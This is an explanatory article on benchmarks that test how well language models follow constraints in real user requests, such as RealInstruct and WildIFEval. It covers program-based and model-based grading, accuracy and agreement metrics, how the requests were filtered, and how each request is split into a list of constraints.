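# Testing language models on real user requests with several constraints, and grading the answers with models instead of people

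## What a constraint is and how following it is scored

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other AI assistants, to produce what a user asked for. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a procedure for judging whether each answer does what the user asked. Judging is hard because many requests carry several conditions at once. One user wanted a Twitter post "with no hashtags" that made fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, promoted AI and kept to a holiday theme. *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) shows the replies of four models, OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Mistral 7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. All four replies joked about humans at the holidays, but all four also included hashtags, such as #NoTagNeeded from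 GPT-4-Turbo.

The user's whole message is an *instruction*. Ferraz and colleagues divide an instruction into a *task*, the main thing the user wants (here, a Twitter post making fun of humanity); an optional *context*, such as a paper the user wants summarized; and *constraints*, which are conditions on the answer. The Twitter request has no context and, on a natural reading, four constraints: no hashtags, a funny and mean tone, promotion of AI, and a holiday theme. An answer that fails to meet a constraint *violates* it. Someone else might count "funny" and "mean" separately, or treat the promotion of AI as part of the task. Either choice would change the number of constraints the post has to meet, so whoever splits the request has some influence on the score.

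### Checking by program and checking by model

A few lines of code can check whether a post contains a hashtag by searching for a # followed by a letter. This kind of test is called a *program check*. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from constraints that code can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, or output in JSON (a data format that software can read). A program check always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and anyone can read the code to see why.

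Even so, program checks make mistakes. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with those words in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text make a simple string comparison fail, so the program reports a violation that no human reader would see. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score. Their code removes asterisks, the first line and the last line, in every combination, and passes the answer if any of the eight resulting versions passes. This raised GPT-4's share of fully correct answers by 2.4 percentage points. The loose score can also pass an answer that breaks a constraint, such as one that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

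No comparable code exists for checking "funny and mean". A program can count characters and match words, but that doesn't separate a mean joke from a kind one. A list of rude words would flag affectionate swearing and miss cold sarcasm. It is no easier to check whether a text suits its audience. A readability formula can measure sentence length, but short sentences may still assume knowledge a high-school student doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues kept to checkable constraints because the standard behind an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is, in their words, "greatly unclear".

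The alternative is to use another language model as a *grader*, which receives the instruction, the answer and a constraint, and returns a verdict of satisfied or violated. Some researchers combine the two methods. *LASER* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, describes a checker that uses a model only for constraints that simple rules cannot verify, such as whether a text is a "funny blog post". The UTU Team, in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), used Python code to check keywords, counts and formats, and a model to judge questions such as whether an answer has the tone of Confucius. Researchers often call constraints that code can check "hard" and those that need a model "soft". *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) counts length and keywords as hard, and style, method and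 structure as soft.

Ferraz and colleagues, whose benchmark RealInstruct consists of requests that people had typed to an assistant for their own purposes, describe the choice between program checks and model graders as a trade-off between precision, which means getting nearly the same reading every time, and accuracy, which means getting readings close to the quantity one wants to know. Program checks are precise, often perfectly so, but they usually require requests written to suit a program, and such requests tend to be unrealistic, which makes the results less accurate. Model graders are less precise, because language models vary in their verdicts, but they can cover what people really ask for. For example, a benchmark limited to program checks could score at most one of the four constraints in the Twitter post example.

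The analogy is flawed in treating grader error as random. Random error averages out over enough answers, but a grader that tends to overlook violations errs in the same direction each time, and a larger sample doesn't correct that. Whether a model-graded benchmark is more accurate therefore depends on the particular grader, whose errors have to be measured.

### Two accuracy scores

Once every constraint has a verdict, there are two obvious ways to add up. Take $N$ instructions, where instruction $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, and let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer to instruction $i$ satisfies its constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of instructions for which the answer satisfies everything:

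$$\text{instruction-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every verdict is 1, so a single hashtag brings it to 0. *Constraint-level accuracy* pools all constraints and takes the share that the answers satisfy:

$$\text{constraint-level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_{ij}}{\sum_{i} m_i}$$

Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met, so it doesn't show how many users got everything they asked for. Instruction-level accuracy does, because it is the share of answers that meet every constraint. In an invented example, a model answers three instructions with three constraints each. If one answer meets all three constraints and the other two meet two apiece, constraint-level accuracy is 7/9, or 78%, but instruction-level accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, and users would notice a failure in the other 67% of answers. If both violations are in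 the same answer instead, constraint-level accuracy is still 78%, but instruction-level accuracy doubles to 67%.

The gap between the share of constraints met and the share of instructions fully satisfied widens as instructions include more constraints. If a model met each constraint with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would fully satisfy 73% of instructions with three constraints and only 43% of those with eight.

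*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark of real requests, reports a "strict" score, which is instruction-level accuracy, and a "soft" score, a variant of the pooled score that first takes the share of satisfied constraints within each instruction and then averages those shares. ("Soft" here does not refer to soft constraints.) In the paper's example, a request asks for a 100-word summary suited to high-school students. The grader passes the answer on audience and fails it on length, so the soft score is 0.5 and the strict score 0. If a second instruction, invented here, had eight constraints, all satisfied, the soft score over both would be the average of 0.5 and 1, or 75%, while pooling all ten constraints would give 9 out of 10, or 90%. The two calculations agree when every instruction has the same number of constraints; otherwise the soft score gives each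 constraint in a short list more weight. *EIFBENCH* (2025) also averages within each test item first, but calls the result "constraint-level accuracy", so readers can't tell from the name alone which calculation a paper used.

IFEval's terms are even easier to misread. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction" for a single constraint and "prompt" for the whole request, so their "prompt-level" accuracy is the instruction-level accuracy defined above, and their "inst-level" accuracy is the constraint-level one. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) translates the terms the same way.

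### Measuring whether a grader agrees with people

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers. Because models satisfy most constraints, a grader can miss many of the violations and still agree with people on most constraints. Here are invented counts for 100 constraints.

| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 76 | 4 | 80 |
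| People: violated | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The grader agrees with people on 86 of the 100 constraints, so its plain accuracy is 86%. A grader that passed every constraint would score 80%, so two error rates are more informative than accuracy. The *miss rate* is the share of violated constraints that the grader passes, here 10 of 20, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of satisfied constraints that it marks as violated, here 4 of 80, or 5%.

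*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the grader's accuracy on satisfied constraints and its accuracy on violated ones. A grader that is right on 95% of satisfied constraints and 50% of violated ones scores 0.725. A grader that passes everything is right on 100% of the satisfied constraints and 0% of the violated ones, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

*F1* scores a grader on one class at a time. For violations, precision ($P$) is the share of the grader's violation verdicts that are right (10 of 14), and recall ($R$) is the share of true violations that it catches (10 of 20). F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. Here it is 0.59. The same calculation for satisfied constraints gives 0.92. *Macro F1* is the average of the two, 0.75, so violations count as much as satisfied constraints even though they are rarer.

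*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, if two annotators gave verdicts at random in the same proportions as before. The chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.86 for "satisfied" plus 0.20 × 0.14 for "violated", or 0.716. Kappa is then 0.144/0.284, about 0.51. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement.

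The next table compares this grader with one that marks every constraint as satisfied. The last column applies the first grader's two error rates to data in which people find 95% of constraints satisfied.

| | Grader above | Passes everything | Grader above, 95% satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| F1 on violations | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |
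| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0 | 0.37 |

In the last column, the grader has the same two error rates as before, but its accuracy is higher and its kappa is lower. Kappa and F1 are therefore hard to compare across data sets with different shares of violations. Balanced accuracy and the two error rates do not have this problem.

Real data look much like the invented case. In the set that Ferraz and colleagues built to test graders, 81.4% of the constraints were satisfied, so a grader that passes everything would have an accuracy of 81.4%, a macro F1 of 44.9% and an F1 of zero on violations. Because of this imbalance, they chose macro F1 as their main measure and contrasted it with the accuracy used in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024). Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of three experts 89% of the time, against 84% for crowd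 workers. The 89% is less impressive the more often the experts said yes. If they had said yes to 85% of the questions, for example, a grader that always said yes would have scored 85%.

Ferraz and colleagues probably calculated their kappas by pooling both annotators' verdicts before working out chance agreement, as in Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that they also report. Cohen's formula gives exactly 0 for any grader that always returns the same verdict, but they list −0.09 for the grader that passes everything and −0.70 for one that fails everything. Pooling the verdicts produces those values. The difference between the two methods is small for a grader whose pass rate is close to the human one. The invented grader gets 0.50 with pooling and 0.51 by Cohen's formula.

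### The first benchmarks

Three benchmarks from late 2023 and early 2024 set the pattern for later work. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, chose 25 types of constraint that code can check and randomly added one to three of them to plain requests such as "write an essay". Some random combinations are illogical, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. The researchers used a language model to remove illogical requests and reword the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

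*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints one level at a time to find the point at which a model starts to fail. A request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. The benchmark has 820 instructions. Programs check the closed-ended ones, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones. GPT-4 sees every earlier version of the instruction so that it can tell which constraint was added at each level. On 100 sampled cases, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% without the earlier versions. These are plain agreement rates, with the drawback described above. Besides the two accuracy scores, which it calls the hard and soft satisfaction rates, *FollowBench* reports how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first, which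 was about three for GPT-4.

InFoBench turns each requirement into a yes/no question. One of its instructions calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. The questions for it include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is a single sentence; if even one review has two sentences, the answer to the second question is "no". Qin and colleagues wrote 2,250 such questions for 500 instructions and score a model by its share of "yes" answers across all the questions. This is nearly constraint-level accuracy, except that some questions are about the task itself ("Does the generated text include hotel reviews?") and are easy to pass.

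The questions made human judges more consistent. Three experts compared models on 50 instructions, first by marking each answer from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Their agreement on which of two models had done better, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, rose from 0.28 to 0.53. This is still moderate agreement, and some of the disagreement comes from the requests. One instruction implies that a questionnaire should be "helpful" to hotel guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people find it hard to agree on what that means.

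IFEval and FollowBench are still used in 2026, but IFEval scores have become harder to interpret. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to a small set of constraints that a program can check, doing well on familiar types and worse on new ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 constraint types. In all of these benchmarks, the constraints came mostly from researchers, experts or language models working on a test, and seldom from people who wanted the answer.

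## How real requests are collected and filtered

RealInstruct and WildIFEval are the two main benchmarks that take both their requests and their constraints from real users. Both start from large public collections of chatbot conversations and keep only a small part. WildIFEval has fewer than one task per hundred conversations in its source. A failure rate measured on either benchmark describes the requests that passed the filters, so interpreting it requires knowing what the filters removed.

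### From ShareGPT to RealInstruct

ShareGPT was a website where people published their conversations with ChatGPT. Ferraz and colleagues took a public copy of these conversations, deleted ChatGPT's replies and discarded everything that wasn't in English. They then used an early version of Mistral 7B to find and remove conversations about code. For each conversation, they gave the model two worked examples and everything the user had typed, and it output "Yes" or "No". Because the model classified whole conversations, a request for a wedding speech would also be removed if the user later asked for a spreadsheet macro in the same conversation.

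The researchers kept only the first message from each remaining conversation. Later messages often depend on earlier ones ("now make it shorter"), so testing a model on them requires the earlier conversation as well.

Mistral 7B then picked out the requests that contain constraints, this time after five worked examples. The prompt lists phrases that signal a constraint, such as "write as if you were" and "avoid mentioning", and instructs the model to answer "No" if a request isn't self-contained, meaning that an assistant would have to ask a question or see more context before starting. The worked examples are less clear-cut than these rules. A request to pitch a social app with "a fun twist" counts as having constraints, but a request for ways to make money from 100 dollars, "as quick as possible with good returns", does not, even though speed and good returns look like conditions on the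 answer.

Finally, the researchers reviewed a subset of the requests themselves. One person marked each request as relevant or not, a second checked those marked relevant, and they kept only the requests both approved. Under their guidelines, reviewers had to reject requests that had no constraints, asked about code, depended on missing context, contained personal information or were harmful. These guidelines don't quite match the classifier's prompt. The prompt's first example of a "Yes" is a request to compare websites with one at a given address, but reviewers were supposed to treat a reference to a web address as a sign that a request isn't self-contained.

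This left a test set of 302 requests with 1,055 constraints and a validation set of 842 requests with 2,500 constraints. The researchers checked the test set's constraint lists by hand but did not check the validation set's. It is unclear from the paper whether anyone reviewed the 842 requests for relevance. RealInstruct's published scores come from the 302 test requests, so a failure rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

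### How many requests carry constraints

The filtering also produced two estimates of how common constraints are. Mistral 7B marked 44% of the English non-code requests as containing constraints, while human reviewers found them in 30% of the requests they checked. Ferraz and colleagues use the 30% figure in their introduction as an estimate for real users' requests in general, although it covers only English requests that don't involve code.

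It is also unclear what the 30% is a share of. The review guidelines describe the job as checking instructions "that the language model marked as containing constraints". If the 30% is a share of those, people confirmed constraints in 30% of 44%, or about 13%, of English non-code requests. The true share would be somewhat higher, because Mistral probably missed some constraints in the 56% it rejected, which nobody reviewed. But the paper's appendix presents the 30% and the 44% as if both were shares of the same pool, which would mean that people confirmed constraints in 30% of all English non-code requests.

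If the reviewers saw only requests that Mistral, the classifier, had marked, they disagreed with it seven times out of ten, which would make it a poor filter without human review. The evidence supports little more than a range of 13% to 44%. Both figures leave out requests that set conditions but need a follow-up question, because the prompt instructs the classifier to answer "No" to those.

Developers who write prompts into their software seem to set more constraints. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in program code, reports an average of 2.28 constraints per prompt. Nearly 14% of the prompts have five or more, and the longest list has 155. A developer writes such a prompt once and runs it many times, so spelling out the constraints is more worthwhile than it is for someone typing a single question. RealInstruct's average of 3.5 constraints per test request isn't comparable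 with the 2.28 average, because RealInstruct includes only requests that have constraints.

### From LMSYS-Chat-1M to WildIFEval

WildIFEval starts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from two public websites: Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from different models, and a demonstration site for Vicuna, an early open model. Lior and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation and filtered out code, toxic language and messages not in English.

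To find requests with constraints, Lior and colleagues reused Ferraz and colleagues' five-example prompt with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B. They ranked the requests by the probability the model gave to "Yes", instead of relying on its yes-or-no answer, and kept the top 10%. A smaller Llama model then split each request into its constraints. They dropped the rare requests with more than eight constraints. They also thinned out 33 constraints that each appeared word for word in more than 40 tasks, so that stock phrases wouldn't influence the scores too much.

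The resulting dataset has 7,523 tasks in the October 2025 version of the paper but had 11,813 in the first version, from March 2025, so two scores "on WildIFEval" may come from different sets of requests. Lior and colleagues relied on the 10% cut to keep out requests without constraints, and they describe no equivalent of RealInstruct's two-person review.

If 44% of the requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M had constraints, which is Mistral's estimate for ShareGPT, keeping 10% of the requests would discard at least 77% of those with constraints. The minimum loss would be two thirds if the true share were 30%, and about a quarter if it were 13%.

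### How the filters may shift the failure rate

Requests that explicitly announce their conditions probably rank highest, since the prompt lists phrases that do this as signals. To take two invented examples, "Make sure to include the price and avoid mentioning competitors" should rank near the top, while "Something short for my grandmother's 80th" should rank lower because it sets a length and an occasion without any such phrase. This could bias the failure rate in either direction. A model is less likely to overlook a condition that the user spells out, which would make the rate too low. But users who spell out their conditions probably set more of them, which would make the rate too high because each condition is another chance to fail. Neither paper reports scores for a sample of the rejected requests, so we can't tell which effect is larger.

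Keeping only first messages probably makes the rate too low. People often add a constraint because the first answer went wrong ("I said no hashtags"), so later messages should contain more than their share of the constraints that models find hard. Later messages also test whether a model still respects a condition from several messages ago. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) analyses the logs of one AI product, where 1,136 users produced 8,537 turns in 4,393 sessions. Keeping only the first turn of each session would discard almost half of the turns. Something failed in 5.6% of the conversations overall but in 16.7% of those with at least five turns. Longer conversations have more chances to go wrong, and these figures count failures of all kinds, so they are only loosely relevant to constraints.

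The rule that a request must be self-contained also removes some hard cases. In one of the classifier's "No" examples, a user wants help writing a Dungeons & Dragons adventure and tells the assistant to ask questions before it answers. A chatbot could easily break this constraint by starting to write immediately. Such requests are hard to grade from a single reply, because the right first reply is a question and most of the other constraints apply to text that doesn't exist yet.

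The two benchmarks filter out coding requests, so they measure failures on writing, advice and similar requests, and their results don't apply to people who use an assistant mainly for programming. Programmers often set precise conditions and notice when a model ignores them, but it is hard to guess whether removing their requests raises or lowers the failure rate.

The cap of eight constraints removes requests that models are especially likely to fail, but Lior and colleagues describe such requests as rare, so the cap should have little effect on the overall rate.

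Some requests that no model could satisfy remain after filtering. One user in RealInstruct wanted text that would "pass AI detection tools", which a model can't ensure and a grader can't confirm by reading. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a constructed benchmark, addressed this problem by having a strong model attempt each task up to eight times and keeping the task only if at least one attempt satisfied every constraint. RealInstruct and WildIFEval have no such filter, so some of the failures they record may be due to impossible requests, although users do make such requests and end up disappointed.

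Lior and colleagues noticed that some of the tasks with many constraints are jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick a model into producing something its developer trained it to refuse. The long list of conditions is part of the trick. The toxicity filter can miss these requests if they are worded politely. A refusal meets few of the constraints, so it counts as a failure to follow instructions even if the developer would call it a success. Because jailbreaks are concentrated among requests with many constraints, refusals could account for part of any drop in scores as the number of constraints grows. Lior and colleagues don't say how many jailbreaks there are, so the size of the effect is unknown.

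RealInstruct should have fewer harmful requests, since its reviewers were told to reject them. But Ferraz and colleagues also write that they did not actively remove harmful content except in flagrant cases.

### Whose requests these are

None of the public collections is a random sample of people who use AI assistants. ShareGPT's contributors chose which conversations to publish, presumably ones they found impressive, useful or funny. Chatbot Arena is a site for comparing models, and some visitors will have typed a puzzle to see which model did better rather than a request they needed answered, so requests from real users can include test questions.

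A third large collection, *WildChat*, contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers collect their transcripts. To gather them, the research institute Ai2 ran two chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a website used mostly by people who work with AI models. WildChat's users, too, are probably more technical than average, and they had a reason to leave out private matters because they knew their conversations would be collected.

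The requests are also old. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts constraints from LMSYS-Chat-1M into simulated conversations, says that LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from April to August 2023. The ShareGPT conversations are from about the same time. People were then writing for much weaker models, and many were trying a chatbot for the first time. These logs therefore test how well a 2026 model handles what people asked for in 2023, and they hardly cover late-2026 uses such as giving an assistant a folder of documents and a page of requirements.

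A user's turn can also contain text that the user didn't write. *RealSWE* (2026) started from 1,589 logged requests to coding assistants and removed 871 of them, more than half. A language model had written 542 of these, mostly plans from the coding tool Claude Code, and software had inserted another 273. Chat logs from 2023 should contain far less of this text, because few people were using such tools then, but they do contain some. One request in RealInstruct, for a week's activities in Hawaii, ends with "Share Prompt", which looks like a button label the user copied along with the text.

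Turns that aren't real user requests can distort a measured failure rate. In the product logs behind *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, 16.1% of the raw turns came from an internal test account or from people clicking on suggested prompts. The product had stored reports for the suggested prompts, so only 0.2% of those turns failed to complete, compared with 7.9% of real ones. If all the removed turns failed at that 0.2% rate, keeping them would have lowered the overall rate from 7.9% to about 6.7%.

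Removing requests that contain personal information protects privacy but makes the remaining set less realistic. Ferraz and colleagues tried to remove all such requests, which is right because users may not have expected researchers to read them. But people often include personal details in the requests where they most need help. For example, the researchers' own prompt for splitting requests includes a follow-up to a sales email that begins "Hi Michael". Removing such requests leaves fewer CVs, complaint letters and replies to colleagues, where the constraints depend on the pasted text. Lior and colleagues describe filters for language, code and toxicity but none for personal information.

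### Overlap with training data, and access to the data

Developers also train models on public logs. Vicuna's developers trained it on ShareGPT conversations, some of which are in RealInstruct. Ferraz and colleagues saw no significant advantage from this overlap, and Vicuna scored lowest of the five models they tested. The low score is weak evidence that the overlap didn't help, since Vicuna might have done even worse without it. Their explanation is more persuasive. They point out that nobody had made sure the replies Vicuna learned from satisfied the constraints. If ChatGPT had added hashtags after a user ruled them out, training on that conversation would teach Vicuna to make the same mistake.

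Overlap with training data probably matters less for these requests than for a mathematics benchmark, because a funny post about the holidays has no single right answer to memorize. It would matter more if a developer trained a model on the same requests and rewarded it for each constraint a grader judged it to have met. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice for program checks, where researchers reuse a benchmark's checking code as the training reward.

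Most developers don't disclose what they train their models on. Ferraz and colleagues, for example, found no reliable information about Mistral's training data. OpenAI already had the ShareGPT conversations in its records because they were conversations with ChatGPT. WildIFEval takes its requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has been public since 2023, so any later model may have been trained on them.

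Outsiders can check WildIFEval more fully than RealInstruct. Lior and colleagues released WildIFEval with their code, the models' answers and the grader's scores. They note that RealInstruct's data "has not been released", and as of December 2026 there is still no sign of a public copy. As a result, nobody outside the original team can grade the same 302 requests with a newer and better grader. Ferraz and colleagues did print 14 sample requests from RealInstruct, their prompts and their guidelines. Another team could run the same filters on the ShareGPT conversations, but it would get a different set of requests and would have to check the constraint lists again.

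### Newer benchmarks

Researchers have built other benchmarks from logs, mostly to measure something other than constraints. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests to scientific agents (AI systems that carry out work in several steps), surveys a number of them. WildBench (2024) has 1,024 tasks chosen from over a million chat logs, with a separate checklist for each task. The tasks were chosen to be challenging, so models would fail more often on WildBench than in ordinary use. Arena-Hard (2024) takes difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat. RealClawBench (2026) rebuilds 281 tasks from developers' sessions with coding agents. It checks the results with programs, so it can include only tasks that a program can check, the same restriction as in IFEval.

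Most benchmarks that focus on constraints use invented ones. Goldstein and colleagues compare seven, including their own LIFT-Bench, and describe each as either manually or synthetically authored. Xu and colleagues wanted ComplexIF to be realistic, but for the half that programs check, they had a model remove every output requirement from existing requests and then added constraints from IFBench. *CCR-Bench* (2026) instead extracts constraints from a large body of existing instructions, groups them, and uses a model to build them into new instructions.

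| | Source of the requests | Source of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| RealInstruct | ShareGPT | The same requests |
| WildIFEval | LMSYS-Chat-1M | The same requests |
| SEQUOR | A model | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| CCR-Bench | A model | Existing instructions, regrouped |
| ComplexIF, program-checked half | Earlier benchmarks | IFBench |
| LIFT-Bench | Wikipedia topics | Automatic generation |

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing graders, combines instructions from real applications with synthetic ones and others from 14 existing benchmarks. It balances the final 2,459 instructions by the number and type of constraints. This helps in comparing graders across types of constraint, but it removes information about how often each type occurs in practice.

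Product logs would be the best source for a failure rate, because they are recent and come from people using the product for their own purposes. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* measures whether answers follow the user's constraints, but its figure for one type of answer is based on only ten cases, and the paper treats that figure as purely descriptive. It also quotes no user text, which protects the users but gives other researchers no requests to test models on.

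## How a request is split into constraints that can be checked

People rarely write requests as lists of conditions, so someone has to turn the user's message into a list of constraints before a grader can check an answer against each one. This step is called *decomposition*, and a mistake in it affects the score of every model tested on that request.

### GPT-4 drafts the list and people correct it

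For RealInstruct, Ferraz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each request with five worked examples and asked it to extract the task, the context and a numbered list of constraints. One example is the sales email request mentioned earlier. The task is to write a follow-up, the context is the old email, and the constraints are "high complexity and burstiness" (burstiness is variation in sentence length) and keeping the email as brief as possible. Asking for the context separately gave more reliable results than asking only for the task and the constraints, although the researchers later recombined the task and context.

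They then checked the lists for the 302 test requests by hand and corrected or rewrote 128 of them (42.4%). They looked for constraints GPT-4 had made up and for ones it had missed, which matter because the benchmark ignores anything that isn't on the list. They removed duplicates and split items that combined unrelated conditions, because a grader would have to reach two verdicts on such an item and combine them. Each constraint also had to be concrete enough to check and make sense on its own, since the grader sees one at a time. Annotators for *IF-RewardBench* correct checklists under nearly the same rules.

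An error rate of 42.4% is high for a step that Ferraz and colleagues elsewhere call "relatively straightforward". Few of the corrections should be cosmetic, because the guidelines told reviewers to edit a list only if leaving it alone would make answers harder to judge. The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models presumably make fewer mistakes. The paper doesn't break the corrections down by type or report how often two reviewers would have written the same list, although all the reviewers first worked through the same 15 requests and discussed their disagreements.

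### Two lists for one request

One RealInstruct user wanted a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters, such as how long a toaster lasts, which one uses the least electricity and whether Mueller makes its appliances in China. Ferraz and colleagues published two lists of constraints for this request. The request appears with eight constraints as a worked example in GPT-4's prompt, and with ten in the test set. The shorter list combines a toaster's lifespan with how often to replace it, and electricity use with wattage. Both lists combine the two questions about where Mueller makes its appliances, so a list of eleven would also be defensible.

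The next table scores four invented blog posts against both lists.

| Blog post | Eight-item list | Ten-item list |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 8 of 8, pass | 10 of 10, pass |
| Omits the lifespan | 7 of 8, fail | 9 of 10, fail |
| Omits the lifespan and when to replace a toaster | 7 of 8, fail | 8 of 10, fail |
| Compares electricity use but doesn't name the lowest user | 8 of 8, pass | 9 of 10, fail |

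Combining or splitting constraints changes constraint-level accuracy, but it doesn't change instruction-level accuracy if every verdict is right. The last post gets different results because the lists differ in content as well as length. The shorter list only requires the post to "compare" toasters on electricity use, while the longer one requires it to identify the toaster that uses the least, as the user asked.

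If the grader makes mistakes, the length of the list also matters. Suppose it wrongly fails 5% of satisfied constraints, independently of one another. A post that satisfies every constraint would then pass with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, on the eight-item list and $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, on the ten-item list.

### Lists that nobody corrected

In the October 2025 version of WildIFEval, GPT-4o wrote the constraint lists with a prompt adopted from RealInstruct, replacing the smaller Llama model mentioned earlier. Lior and colleagues describe no human review of the lists and acknowledge that using a model for this step can introduce errors. If GPT-4o's lists needed correction as often as GPT-4's did, about 3,200 of the 7,523 tasks would have a faulty list. The real number is probably lower because GPT-4o is the newer model, but the paper gives no estimate.

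At least one of the examples printed in the paper leaves out a constraint. A user pasted in an article about restaurants in Hanoi and asked for each restaurant's name and the first three sentences of its description, copied word for word in a given format. The list of constraints for this request includes only the format and the ban on paraphrasing, so an answer that copied one sentence per restaurant would get full marks.

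A missing constraint can only raise instruction-level accuracy, because there is one less way to fail, and an invented constraint can only lower it. The model in the earlier example, which meets each constraint with probability 0.9, would fully satisfy 66% of requests with four constraints, but would appear to satisfy 73% if each list left one out. If one list in five omitted a constraint, the overall score would be about 1.5 percentage points too high. Comparisons between models should be less affected, because every model is graded against the same lists.

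There is weak evidence that models leave out or combine constraints more often than they invent them. RealInstruct's corrected test lists average 3.5 constraints, while its uncorrected validation lists average 3.0. But the two sets contain different requests, and the validation requests may have fewer constraints to begin with.

Ferraz and colleagues also tested how much a human-checked list of constraints helps when a model revises its own answers. Mistral 7B answers a request and lists the request's constraints, a second model trained to find violations points them out, and Mistral rewrites the answer. Mistral fully satisfied 80.5% of RealInstruct's requests when it used its own lists and 82.4% when it used the human-checked ones. The difference is about six requests, so unchecked lists did little harm here. The final scores used the checked lists in both cases, so the experiment doesn't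 show what happens when the scoring relies on a faulty list.

Studies of checklists for judging answers in general find bigger differences. *RubricBench* (2026) compares criteria written by models with criteria written by people for the same requests. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, with the advantage of working from broad criteria that people chose. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written lists with human ones improved graders' accuracy by an average of 27% on RubricBench's 1,147 pairs of answers. In one case, a user asked for something infeasible. The human list required the answer to admit this, but the model's list checked for details such as particular software libraries. A grader using the model's list therefore rejected the honest answer and accepted one that only looked complete.

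These results probably overstate the problem for RealInstruct and WildIFEval. RubricBench's pairs are deliberately hard, and recognizing that a request isn't feasible takes judgment about what a good answer would be. By contrast, a ban on hashtags is stated in the request, so the model only has to copy it out. A more relevant finding in the survey is that lists by the same model are consistent with one another, but lists by different models diverge. A benchmark's scores could therefore change if its developers switched to another model to split up the requests.

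Researchers are also developing automatic checks for the lists. *RubricRAG* (2026) measures the share of human criteria that no generated criterion resembles ("missed"), the share of generated criteria that resemble no human one ("hallucinations"), and the share of pairs of generated criteria that are too similar. A valid criterion that the human overlooked therefore counts as a hallucination.

A list is harder to check without a reference to compare it with. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) examined how different faults affect quality scores. When criteria were missing, the remaining ones still looked sound individually, and merged criteria looked more relevant than separate ones. A reviewer has to reread the request to find omissions. Experts wrote the checklists for AdvancedIF, another benchmark.

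Even a reasonable checklist doesn't help every grader. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) gives examples from InFoBench in which a checklist brought the scores given by the open model Gemma 2 27B closer to human scores but moved those given by the smaller Qwen2.5 7B further away.

### Vague wishes and unstated expectations

Some requests are hard to turn into constraints, even for a careful reviewer. Almost no email is literally "as brief as possible", because the writer could nearly always cut another word. RealInstruct keeps the user's phrase and leaves the grader to decide what counts as brief. In WildIFEval, a request to keep sentences "as short as possible" became "Maintain short sentences", which is easier to satisfy. A 50-word limit would be easier to check, but the user didn't set one.

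Optional wishes cause a similar problem. In another of the prompt's worked examples, a user wants a rap about AI and says it "would be cool" if it had a catchy chorus. The list turns this into the constraint that the song "may have a very catchy chorus". No song can violate this, but a grader might still fail a rap without a chorus. In a third example, a user wants an essay about a trip to Taiwan for history students and mentions that the writer "can add historical events". The list includes this option in the constraint about the audience, so a grader could penalize an essay for leaving out something the user didn't require. GPT-4 received both examples as patterns for every list it wrote.

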